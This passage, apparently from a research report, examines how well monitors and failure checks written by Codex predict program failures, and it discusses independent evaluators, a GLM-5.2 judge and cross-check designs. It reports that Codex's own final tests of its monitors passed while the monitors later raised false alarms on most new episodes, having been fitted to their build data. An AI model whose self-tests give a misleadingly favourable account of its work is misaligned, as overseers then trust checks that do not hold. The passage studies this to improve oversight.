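The check on divers was not much use for predicting failure, although it contains real knowledge of Seaquest and an expert would probably approve it. It describes how the game works, while the more useful progress deadline describes what the program is supposed to achieve. A human could also write a check with this weakness, but the experts who wrote checks for video and heart-rhythm models had already seen the mistakes they wanted to catch. Codex had seen its programs fail during development, but not under the later changes.

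It therefore seems reasonable to treat a model's rule as a proposal, whatever its source, and to judge it by its lift on failures that the model was not shown. The model's own tests are weak evidence. In one experiment, Codex had to test its broad monitors on ordinary episodes before finishing. The final test typically covered six episodes and raised no alarm, but every monitor later raised one in at least 90% of new ordinary episodes. At that rate, six independent episodes would all pass at most one time in a million. Codex had evidently fitted the monitors to the recordings it used to build them.

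The failures used to test checks also need to come from a source other than the checks' author. In Cao and colleagues' study, a separate evaluator scored the programs, but isolated Codex sessions wrote most of the changes to the game. Codex could have overlooked the same possibilities in writing the changes as in writing the checks. The researchers wrote nine changes themselves, which partly test this. Under those nine changes, the checks written with the extra paragraph missed 4% of 50 failures, about the same rate as under Codex's changes.

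Using a different model as the judge does not guarantee a correct answer either. The researchers gave GLM-5.2, which had written none of the programs, daily summaries from the autoscaling task and asked it whether the service had changed. In 57% of the failing Codex deployments, it answered yes before any change had happened.

The AppWorld programs written with the extra paragraph gathered some independent evidence while running. They read the same information in two ways, for example by asking an app for a filtered list and also filtering the full list themselves, and raised an alarm if the results differed. Like comparing a car's camera with its laser scanner, this check misses errors that both sources share. If both lists omit the same item, they match and the report is wrong. To find such errors, someone would have to audit a random sample of the reports that raised no alarm, using a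 record from outside the app.
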